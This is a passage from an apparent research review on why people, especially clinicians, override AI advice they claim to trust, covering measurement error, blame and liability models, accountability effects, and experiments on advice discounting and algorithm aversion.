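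Kopka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their trust items. They recorded only one decision for each person, so the reliability of their reliance measure is unknown. If it were 0.6, the observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a true correlation of 0.35 / √(0.94 × 0.6), or about 0.47, and trust would account for 22% of the variation in reliance instead of 12%. If it were 0.3, the true correlation would be 0.66, and trust would account for 43%. A value that low is plausible, because someone who accepts the AI's advice about one set of symptoms may well reject it about another.

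Measurement error could therefore explain a good part of the apparent gap between trust and reliance, but probably not all of it. An agreement rate over 15 decisions should be steadier than a single choice, yet Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25. Their task and questionnaire were different, so this is suggestive at best.

Some of the evidence for trust questionnaires also concerns intentions, which people do not always carry out. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues predicts the intention to rely on a system.

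Filling in a trust questionnaire might also change what people do next, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Someone who has just written that she trusts a system may follow it to be consistent, or the questions may prompt her to start checking it. Schrills and colleagues tested for this by giving participants either a long or a short questionnaire, before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the length nor the timing affected how often people agreed with the AI. With 149 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely, at least for tasks of this kind.

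### What a weak correlation leaves open

A correlation does not measure the size of the gap between trust and reliance. Suppose three doctors rate their trust in a system at 6, 8 and 10 out of 10, and switch to its answer in 10%, 20% and 30% of disagreements. The correlation is a perfect 1, but all three say they trust the system and stick to their own answer in most disagreements. A bias that made everyone discount advice by the same proportion would reduce reliance without weakening the correlation.

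Levels of trust and reliance are hard to compare directly, because a person can trust an AI system without handing it every decision. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For each mushroom, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. A correct decision earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points for some participants and 25 for others. The AI was right about 16 of the 20 mushrooms, so delegating every decision would have earned 140 points even under the heavier penalty. People who said they trusted the AI still did not always delegate to it, but a participant who felt sure about a particular mushroom could reasonably decide that one herself.

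Low correlations show that something other than stated trust has a large influence on reliance, possibly confidence in one's own answer, the difficulty of the case, liking for the system, or chance. Accountability is unlikely to explain the low correlations in most of these experiments, because the participants were largely students and online volunteers who had no one to answer to. It may still widen the gap between stated trust and reliance in hospitals and other workplaces, but none of these studies varied whom the participants had to answer to.

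## Models of the choice to override a trusted system

Trust questionnaires measure people's views of the AI system, but the decision to override it also depends on how good they think their own answer is. In the simplest model of reliance, people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise do the job their own way.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

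John Lee, who later co-wrote *Trust in automation*, and his doctoral supervisor, Moray, published this model in 1994. Lee had already run four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992). *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the set-up. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

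Suppose the radiographer with the wrist X-ray thinks that the AI system is right about 80% of images like this one and that she is right about 90%. She can override the system without contradicting her trust in it. If she thought she was right about only 70% of such images, the same level of trust would lead her to change her report.

In Lee's second experiment, trust, self-confidence and each participant's standing preference for manual or automatic control together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. Patton's review found that trust alone explained about 2%. Comparing these figures exaggerates the importance of self-confidence, because Lee followed the same people over time and included their preferences in the model. Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely changed how they ran a subsystem during a session, so their preferences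 may explain much of the variation.

Patton later directly tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not increase their use of it, which fits the model because their self-confidence had not fallen. In a task of detecting hostile ships, use also depended on how heavy people felt their workload was, a factor the model leaves out.

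If the model is right, trust and reliance should correlate only weakly, even among people with no bias and no fear of blame. Two doctors who both rate their trust in a system at 8 out of 10 will behave differently if one rates her own judgement at 6 and the other at 9. But researchers have to measure self-confidence separately, before the decision and on the same scale as trust, because the model can explain any override if they infer self-confidence from the decision.

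The model also doesn't require people's confidence to be accurate. If it were accurate for each case, people would mostly keep their own answer when it was right. But the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment were usually wrong when they kept their own answer over the AI's. The scoring somewhat exaggerates how often they were wrong, but accurate confidence is still unlikely to explain their choices.

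### Misjudging the better option, or knowingly rejecting it

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error in choosing between an automated and a manual option. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that she has a choice. In an appraisal error, she misjudges how good one or both options are. In an action error, she knows which option has the worse expected outcome and chooses it anyway. Researchers later called this an intent error.

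The radiographer would make a recognition error if she filed her report without noticing that the system had marked the image. Habit or inattention can cause this. It is a form of disuse but not an override, because she never saw the advice. Experiments that show every participant the advice rule out this error, but in a busy hospital it could explain some of the cases in which the final report differs from the AI's output.

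Appraisal depends on how people estimate their own ability and the automation's. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to tend to overrate themselves, and often to start out overrating automation too. Students about to work with an imperfect automated aid expected it to make about 14 errors in 200 trials, while those about to get help from another student expected about 46. The two biases have opposite effects on whether people override the automation, so the result depends on which is larger. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the radiographer 80%. If she credits the AI with 93% and herself with 95%, she will override it, even though she trusts it more than its accuracy justifies. Egocentric discounting has a similar effect when she gives the AI's advice too little weight because her own reasons are more vivid to her.

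An intent error needs a different explanation, because the person already knows the system is more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people like to feel in control of the outcome and may feel a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student, choosing whether a reward should depend on her own answers or the aid's, wrote that using her own seemed "more 'fair' to me". Competition is another possible motive. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) expected people to resist automation more when they had invested more in working without it.

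Accountability raises the stakes of a decision, but no firm prediction follows from Dzindolet and colleagues' framework about whether this will increase or reduce disuse of automation. They argue that heavy penalties for failure make people put more effort into the task themselves and use automation less, sometimes to the point of disuse. They also predict, however, that larger rewards or penalties in their own experiments would have reduced disuse. Both could be true, because people can put the extra effort into doing the task or into deciding whether to rely on themselves or the automation.

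The idea of an intent error is ambiguous in another way, because an option can have a worse expected outcome for the patient but a better one for the radiographer.

### When blame makes the less accurate choice cheaper

For example, suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the radiographer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both will be right in 72 and both wrong in 2. Only the AI will be right in 18, and only the radiographer in 8. They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them, or 69%. If the two tended to miss the same fractures, they would disagree less often, but the AI would be right in an even larger share of the disagreements.

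Now let each error cost 10, and suppose the radiographer minds that cost as much as the patient does. She also expects extra blame, F, for an error she makes by following the AI, and extra blame, S, for an error she makes by sticking to her own answer. If she does the same thing in all 26 disagreements, the costs to her are:

cost of following = 8 × (10 + F)

cost of overriding = 18 × (10 + S)

| Blame for following (F) | Blame for overriding (S) | Cost of following | Cost of overriding | Cheaper for her |
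|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 180 | Following |
| 12.5 | 0 | 180 | 180 | Neither |
| 20 | 0 | 240 | 180 | Overriding |
| 15 | 15 | 200 | 450 | Following |

If nobody blames her for overriding, overriding has the lower expected loss once F exceeds 12.5. If she expects blame of 15 either way, following has a much lower expected loss because it leads to fewer errors. Equal blame, however heavy, never makes overriding the better choice here. Overriding is better only when F is so much larger than S that 10 + F exceeds 2.25 × (10 + S).

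When F is 20 and S is 0, overriding leaves the radiographer 60 better off and her patients 100 worse off, because she makes 20 errors in 100 cases instead of 10. She has judged the AI correctly, and she cares about her patients as much as they could ask. Her choice is an intent error by the standard of accuracy, but it is rational given the blame she expects. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which an agent who is supposed to act for others has interests of her own. Accountability is a common remedy, but *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) discusses how it can make the problem worse.

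Unequal blame also changes how sure she has to be that the AI is right in a particular case. She should follow it if her probability that it is right is above:

(10 + F) / (20 + F + S)

Without any blame, the threshold is 50%. If F is 20 and S is 0, it rises to 75%, and she will reject some advice that she thinks is probably correct. If F is 0 and S is 20, it falls to 25%, and she will accept some advice that she thinks is probably wrong. Fear of blame can therefore lead to under-reliance or over-reliance, and knowing only that she fears blame is not enough to predict which.

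F and S stand for the blame she expects, taking into account how likely she thinks it is. Both would be high for the Jordanian cardiologist who foresaw trouble whether a physician followed the AI or ignored it. A mistaken expectation would affect her choice just as much as a realistic one.

### Liability and standard care

The best-known legal argument about doctors and AI describes a situation in which S is close to zero. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) starts from the rule that physicians must provide the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would. In its example, the standard dose of the cancer drug bevacizumab for a patient with ovarian cancer is 15 mg per kilogram every three weeks, and an AI system might recommend a much higher dose.

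If the doctor gives the standard dose and the patient does badly, the law generally protects her, even if the AI was right to recommend a higher dose. If she follows the AI and it was wrong, she may be liable. Her safest course legally is therefore to use AI only to confirm the standard treatment. Patients who need a different treatment lose out. According to a summary of the argument in the trade publication MedTech Dive, this could mean giving up the benefit of an AI that outperforms a human.

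This gives doctors a reason to stick to standard care, which may differ from their own judgement. Suppose the AI recommends the standard dose and the doctor prefers a higher one. If she overrides it and the patient is harmed, she will have departed from both standard care and the AI's advice, so the law gives her a reason to follow the AI. The professionals in Jordan who planned to protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice reasoned in much the same way.

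The argument applies less clearly to the wrist X-ray. Professional standards can specify how carefully a radiographer should examine an image, but not whether this wrist is broken. Neither "fracture" nor "no fracture" is standard, so she can't protect herself by giving the conventional answer.

Price and colleagues reasoned from general legal principles because there was essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that relying on AI would become a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations". In the calculation above, F would fall while S was still near zero. Doctors could then have less to lose by following the AI, even before any of them had been held liable for ignoring it.

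### A physician who can choose not to ask

The calculation assumes that the person already has the AI's advice. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a physician who first decides whether to consult the AI and then whether to follow it. She is choosing between a standard and a nonstandard treatment and starts with some probability that the standard one is right. If she consults the AI, she uses Bayes' rule to combine that probability with the AI's known accuracy. If she was 80% sure of the standard treatment and a 90% accurate AI recommends the other, the chance that the AI is right is 69%, as in the radiographer's disagreements.

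In Dai and Singh's model, the physician cares about the patient's health and, to an adjustable degree, about her own income and liability. They compare the prevailing legal rule, where the test is standard care, with an emerging rule, where the test is the AI's recommendation.

| AI recommends | Physician prescribes | Liable for harm under the prevailing rule? | Liable for harm under the emerging rule? |
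|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

The AI's advice still has some effect on liability under the prevailing rule. A physician who prescribes the nonstandard treatment faces lower expected liability if the AI recommended it and higher expected liability if the AI advised against it, because either side in a lawsuit can use the AI's output as evidence.

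A physician who cared only about the patient would consult the AI when she was unsure and would always follow its answer. If consulting a 90% accurate AI had almost no downside, she would do so whenever her confidence in the standard treatment was between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, no answer from the AI should change her choice of treatment.

A physician with other interests can behave very differently. If the insurer pays her each time she uses the AI, she may consult it when she is already certain and ignore the answer. The AI will probably agree with her then, so she runs little legal risk. When she is less certain, she may avoid consulting it, because a contrary recommendation would count against her if she ignored it and the patient came to harm. Dai and Singh find that she may also prescribe the standard treatment without consulting it when the nonstandard treatment would bring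 in too little extra income to make up for the liability.

A doctor can be less willing to use an AI when it is more accurate. Suppose she is almost certain that a patient needs the nonstandard treatment and will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. In the model, harm comes only from choosing the wrong treatment, so if the patient is harmed, the standard treatment was the right one. An 80% accurate AI would have recommended the standard treatment in 80% of such cases, and a 95% accurate AI in 95%. The output of a more accurate AI is therefore more likely to contradict her decision in court.

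Making the AI's recommendation the legal standard reduces under-use of the AI for some patients but increases it for others. Dai and Singh find that paying physicians only when they follow the AI reduces unnecessary use but does not stop them from avoiding the AI when it would help.

The physician in the model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and revises her beliefs perfectly, so she can't make an appraisal error. The model therefore shows that income and liability can produce harmful decisions without any bias, but not that real physicians decide this way. It also implies that a low override rate can be misleading, because a physician who consults the AI only when she expects it to agree with her will rarely have to override it.

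### When accountability improves thinking

In the models of blame and liability, accountability changes the consequences of an error for the decision maker, but it can also change how carefully she thinks. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability is the standard account of when it does. People think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience will judge how they reached the decision. Under other conditions, accountability often leads people to say what the audience wants to hear or to defend what they have already decided.

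Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested part of this theory on 325 people. The participants gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to a liberal participant, a conservative one, or one whose opinions they did not know. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

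The results supported all three of Tetlock and colleagues' predictions. People who knew what their audience thought shifted their views towards it. Those who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, thought about the issues in more complex ways and considered possible objections. People who had already taken a position and expected to defend it put most of their effort into justifying it. These were political opinions with no correct answer, so more complex thinking was not necessarily more accurate.

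The theory implies that the order of events matters when people receive advice from an AI. The radiographer wrote her report before she saw the system's verdict. If she expects to have to defend that report, she will tend to look for reasons why the system is wrong. If she had known from the start that a colleague would review her reasoning, and had not settled on an answer before seeing the system's verdict, she would be more likely to take it seriously. And if she knows that her head of department is enthusiastic about the system, it is easiest for her to agree with it.

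Being judged on outcomes can make people defensive. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers write that intelligence analysts may stay close to the consensus because their managers can't fire everyone, or they may keep defending a forecast that has failed. For a doctor, the consensus might be the usual treatment or, once everyone uses the AI, its recommendation.

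Judging people on their reasoning, or process accountability, also has problems. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can turn into a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override could end up with well-written reasons and no better decisions. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen add that process accountability may help only when people need to weigh and combine all the information. Tetlock and Mellers also cite evidence that accountability can make people more easily distracted by weak clues. A doctor who searches a case more thoroughly may therefore find more reasons to reject correct advice.

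These conditions are hard to meet. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that people also need to respect the audience they will answer to. Ordinary hospital accountability often does not meet the conditions, because a complaint or lawsuit usually follows a bad outcome, when the doctor has already committed herself to a decision.

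### How evidence could separate the explanations

If people had accurate confidence in themselves and in the AI, and cared only about being right, their overrides would usually be correct. When most overrides are wrong, researchers need to find out whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, felt they ought to decide for themselves, or expected more blame for following it. Changing one feature of the situation at a time would affect these three groups differently:

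| Change in the situation | People who misjudge who is more accurate | People who feel they ought to decide for themselves | People who expect more blame for following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn how accurate they and the AI are | Fewer overrides | Little change | Little change |
| Nobody can trace the decision to them | Little change | Little change | Fewer overrides |
| Both kinds of error bring the same extra blame | Little change, unless they think harder | Fewer overrides | Fewer overrides |

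In the last row, more blame leads to fewer overrides. Suppose the radiographer expects blame of 20 for each error when she follows the system and none when she overrides it. Her expected loss is then 240 for following and 180 for overriding. Adding 20 to the blame in both cases raises these to 400 and 540, so following now has the lower loss. This happens because overriding leads to more errors, and each one brings the extra blame. The same arithmetic would weigh against a moderate preference for deciding for herself.

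Another way to test the models is to vary when the radiographer learns about the blame. In the blame calculation, she can learn about it before or after she forms her first opinion with the same result, as long as she knows when she makes the final decision, but in Lerner and Tetlock's theory the timing matters a great deal. If people who learn early that they must justify their decision use the AI better than people who learn late, accountability is affecting how they think as well as what they stand to lose.

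Even these tests will not always show whether someone overrode the system from fear of blame or from an appraisal error, because motives can influence beliefs. A radiographer who fears having to explain a changed report may persuade herself that the system is wrong about this image. If a researcher then asks whether she or the system is more accurate, she will sincerely say that she is, and her fear of blame will look like an appraisal error. Researchers can guard against this by asking about accuracy both before and after participants learn whether they will have to justify their decisions.

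## Laboratory experiments on cognitive biases

If people override a good machine only because they underrate it, they should stop once they learn how good it is. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested this in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007). Participants did 200 training trials of a target-detection task, then chose between relying on themselves and relying on a machine that made about half as many errors. With neither feedback nor further training, the rate of disuse was 84%. It was 55% among participants who learned how many errors they and the machine had made, and 29% among those who also received scenario training meant to prevent intent errors (relying on oneself despite knowing the machine is better).

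The drop from 84% to 55% is a rough measure of appraisal error, because these people needed only the error counts to rely on the automation. The remaining 55% knew the counts and still relied on themselves, much like someone who trusts a system and then decides alone. Some may have had a reason, such as expecting to improve after practising 200 times or doubting the figures. But scenario training further cut disuse by almost half, which suggests that many of them were making intent errors.

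In their 2009 experiment, Beck, McKinney and colleagues tested whether people rely on themselves partly because they are competing with the machine. They called this influence the John Henry effect, after the legendary railway worker who raced a steam drill. Some participants chose between their own performance and the machine's, and others between another person's performance and the machine's. All of them knew how many errors each option had made. Those who could choose their own performance were less likely to use the machine, both when it was the better option and when it was the worse one, so their preference for themselves sometimes helped them. A general dislike of machines would not explain the difference between the groups, because it should also have affected those choosing between the machine and another person.

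In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a similar difference without giving anyone error counts. They asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any information about the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% of those whose alternative was their own. People in this second group were on average more confident in the algorithm (3.72) than in themselves (2.86), yet a third of them chose themselves. The averages don't show whether that third had rated the algorithm higher, so we can't tell how many people made an intent error.

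### Giving one's own estimate too much weight

In most decisions with AI advice, people can move part of the way towards the advice instead of choosing between their own judgement and the machine's. They usually move too little. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*.

Take the manager who forecasts next month's orders. Suppose her forecasts typically miss by 20 orders and the AI's by 10, their errors are independent, and neither tends to forecast too high or too low. If she puts a weight of w on the AI's forecast, the typical error of her final forecast is:

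√[(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²]

| Weight on the AI's forecast | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 |

The best weight for the AI's advice is 0.8. At 0.3, she gets only about half of the possible improvement. She would do better to copy the AI than to give it any weight below 0.6. *Context of advice* points out that even giving both estimates equal weight discounts the advice when the adviser is more accurate.

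Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much weight people give to advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each of their estimates again beside another student's and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it less than 0.5. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

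The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. The more accurate students were right to give it less weight, but both groups gave it too little. If errors were independent and the average errors are a fair guide to accuracy, the right weights would have been roughly 0.47 for the more accurate half and 0.64 for the rest.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. A student who remembers reading about the Suez Canal in a novel set in the 1890s has some support for her guess, but the adviser gives her only a date. The explanation also accounts for the more knowledgeable students' behaviour, because they could recall more evidence for their own answers. It should apply at least as strongly to an AI system that gives an answer without reasons.

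The students in this experiment discounted advice even though they typed their answers in private and nobody asked them to justify anything. People can therefore under-rely on advice without fearing blame, although fear of blame could still add to the effect.

Discounting did these students little harm, because their advisers were other students who were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced the students' errors by only another 3% to 6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Discounting does more harm as the adviser becomes more accurate. In the manager's case, if the AI's typical error were also 20, a weight of 0.3 would give an error of 15.2, compared with 14.1 at the best weight. When the AI's typical error is 10, the same weight makes her error 60% larger than it needs to be.

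### Preferring an algorithm and still underweighting it

Whereas Yaniv's advisers were human, Logg and colleagues tested whether people treat algorithms differently by giving everyone identical advice and varying only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of song rankings (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people) and of whether two people would find each other attractive (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to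 advice from people.

These findings are compatible with people giving AI too little weight. People who show algorithm appreciation give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but they may still give it less weight than its accuracy justifies.

In a further experiment with 671 people, some received an estimate from one randomly chosen person, and the others received one from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for one equally accurate person, but close to 1 for an average of 314 people, because individual errors mostly cancel out and the participant's own estimate adds almost nothing. Participants therefore underused the algorithm's advice more, even though they gave it more weight. They fell short of the right weight by about 0.66 with the algorithm and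 about 0.26 with the person.

People also give human advice little extra weight when it comes from more people. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe research in which participants gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. Someone with this habit will tend to undervalue any system that draws on far more cases than one person could see, even if she considers it the best adviser available.

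Experience with the task did not help people make better use of advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting problems to 301 online participants and 70 professionals who worked on US national security. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. The study included only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them, about sanctions after a cyber attack, was badly wrong. Still, the result fits Yaniv's finding about knowledgeable students and the remarks of senior doctors who relied on their years of experience.

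### Overrating one's own skill

Overconfidence is a different problem from egocentric discounting. An overconfident person overestimates her own accuracy, then gives the advice a weight that would be right if her estimate were correct.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment that compared 249 people's estimates of their own performance with how well they had done. Those who overestimated themselves tended to rely too little on the AI.

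In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting deception departed further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation does not show whether they were actually worse than the AI. Their belief in their own skill would also explain less of the disagreement if they formed it partly to make sense of it afterwards.

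Declining advice may also be associated with growing confidence in oneself. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. For each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI, then decided whether to look at a plan written by an OpenAI model. They asked for it 81% of the time. They were less likely to ask if they were confident in themselves and more likely if they were confident in the AI.

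After finishing their plans, people rated their self-confidence again, and it had risen more among those who had declined the AI's advice. Their plans covered 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for plans written with the AI's help. But they were twice as likely to include an important step that the researchers had secretly removed from the AI's plan (30% against 15%), so their confidence had some basis.

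This suggests a loop in which people decline advice, feel more capable, and decline it again. However, participants chose whether to see the advice, and those who declined may have differed from the others in ways the ratings did not measure. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This is evidence against the simplest version of the loop, in which going without advice makes people surer of themselves.

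People can also reject good advice because the AI's stated confidence is too low. If a system displays 60% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, a user who is justifiably 70% sure of her own answer has good reason to override it. Researchers cannot distinguish her from a user who is overconfident by looking at override rates alone.

### Advice that agrees and advice that disagrees

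Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and look for faults in evidence that contradicts it. With AI advice, this would mean accepting the system's answer when it matches one's own and questioning it when it doesn't.

Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose the radiographer is right about 95% of the images she finds easy, the AI is right about 90% of them, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about one of these images, the chance that the AI is right is only 32%. Disagreement is therefore a fair reason to doubt the system on the kinds of case where she is more accurate. To show bias, researchers need evidence that people doubt the system more than the difference in accuracy justifies.

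Yaniv found that some people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. He gave 48 students advice at three distances from their first estimates. The more knowledgeable half gave it a weight of 0.33 when it was near, 0.27 at an intermediate distance and 0.17 when it was far away. The less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern. A very distant estimate may be a wild guess, so some of this decline could have been sensible.

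A much larger experiment seems at first to show the reverse. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces over 160 rounds. Participants stated how likely it was that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. People whose first answers were extreme barely moved when the AI agreed with them, because they had little room to move. When it contradicted them, they moved further than people who had been unsure.

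A perfect reasoner would show the opposite pattern. When a 90% accurate AI disagreed with her, her confidence in its answer would rise from 50% to 90% (40 points) if she had been unsure, but only from 5% to 32% (27 points) if she had been nearly certain it was wrong. The participants who held strong views were therefore, if anything, unusually responsive to contradiction. These results do not fit a simple confirmation bias, in which the most convinced people listen least.

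The two experiments conflict less than they seem to because they used different measures. Yaniv reported movement as a share of the distance to the advice, while Kovach and colleagues reported how far people moved. Multiplying the weights of Yaniv's knowledgeable students by the average distances gives shifts of about 8, 14 and 16 years. These students also moved further when the advice was further away, but less than proportionally.

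Agreement may do more damage by making people overconfident. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which advice that matched people's first opinion could worsen their overconfidence. Two readers of an X-ray who miss the same fracture will both feel reassured. A radiographer's trust in a system may also grow mainly from the many cases in which it agrees with her. She would then sincerely rate it highly without being willing to follow it when it disagrees with her.

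People can give too much weight to agreement, even within a single AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, participants who saw them followed the overall advice more, although in this set of cars agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Showing the two conclusions made no difference when they conflicted.

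Overall, participants lowered their accuracy by overriding the AI. They went against it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, because they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But this difference was too small. When a system is right three times out of four, a person has to be three times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right to match its accuracy. Depending on what they saw, the groups judged between 62% and 67% of prices correctly, while copying the AI would have given them 75%.

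These participants saw the advice and the car together and did not record a first opinion, so the experiment cannot show whether they stuck to an existing view or formed a mistaken one while looking at the advice.

### After the AI makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion is probably the best-known explanation for why people reject good advice from machines. The term comes from *Algorithm aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their experiments, participants chose between an algorithm's forecast and a human forecast, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of human errors, including their own.

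The usual explanation for why people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake is that they expect it to be nearly perfect, whereas they expect people to make mistakes. These expectations may not fully explain the loss of trust, because human advisers also lose trust when they make mistakes. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation seems easier to lose than to gain.

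In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or had no preference. Other researchers often cite these experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which Logg and colleagues point out is a misreading. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes aversion and appreciation as opposing tendencies, but the same person could show both, preferring the algorithm at first and losing that preference after it makes an error.

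Schultze and Darrah report in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* that there is little evidence of algorithm aversion in experiments where people form an estimate, receive advice and then revise. One possible reason is that few of these experiments let participants discover that the algorithm is good but imperfect. Schultze and Darrah therefore ran a preregistered study designed to bring out aversion, but found algorithm appreciation instead. Adding a human to the algorithm's process did not make people rely on it more. Similarly, in a 2022 demand-forecasting experiment, forecasters' trusting beliefs about the algorithm fell sharply after feedback, but the weight they gave it barely changed.

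The response format may explain why aversion appears in experiments where people choose between two forecasters but rarely in those where they revise an estimate. The choice is all or nothing, so a small loss of confidence can reverse it. People revising an estimate can respond to the same loss by moving slightly less towards the advice. No study described here tests this explanation directly.

Algorithm aversion also has limited relevance to people who say they trust an AI system and then override it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that seeing an algorithm make errors lowered people's confidence in it and made them less likely to choose it. Someone who loses confidence in a system and stops using it is acting in line with her attitude. Aversion could still produce a gap between stated trust and behaviour if she still trusts the system in general but avoids it for the kind of case where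 she saw it fail.

### Combining the AI's reading with one's own

People who take AI advice seriously still have to combine it with what they already know, which is hard to do well. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The researchers measured correctness against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Some participants read the same images both with and without the AI's estimate, so the researchers could see how it changed an individual radiologist's judgement.

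The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Access to its estimates reduced the average difference between their answers and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

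Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors, which they describe using odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence that is nine times as likely when an abnormality is present as when it is absent should multiply the odds by nine. In the model that best matched the radiologists' answers, the rule was approximately:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

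Someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would have both exponents equal to 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% and the AI's evidence has a strength of nine. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. Under the estimated rule, they rise to only 0.52, or 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The exponents varied between radiologists and between models, but in all three models the researchers compared, the AI's evidence counted for at most about half as much as the radiologist's own.

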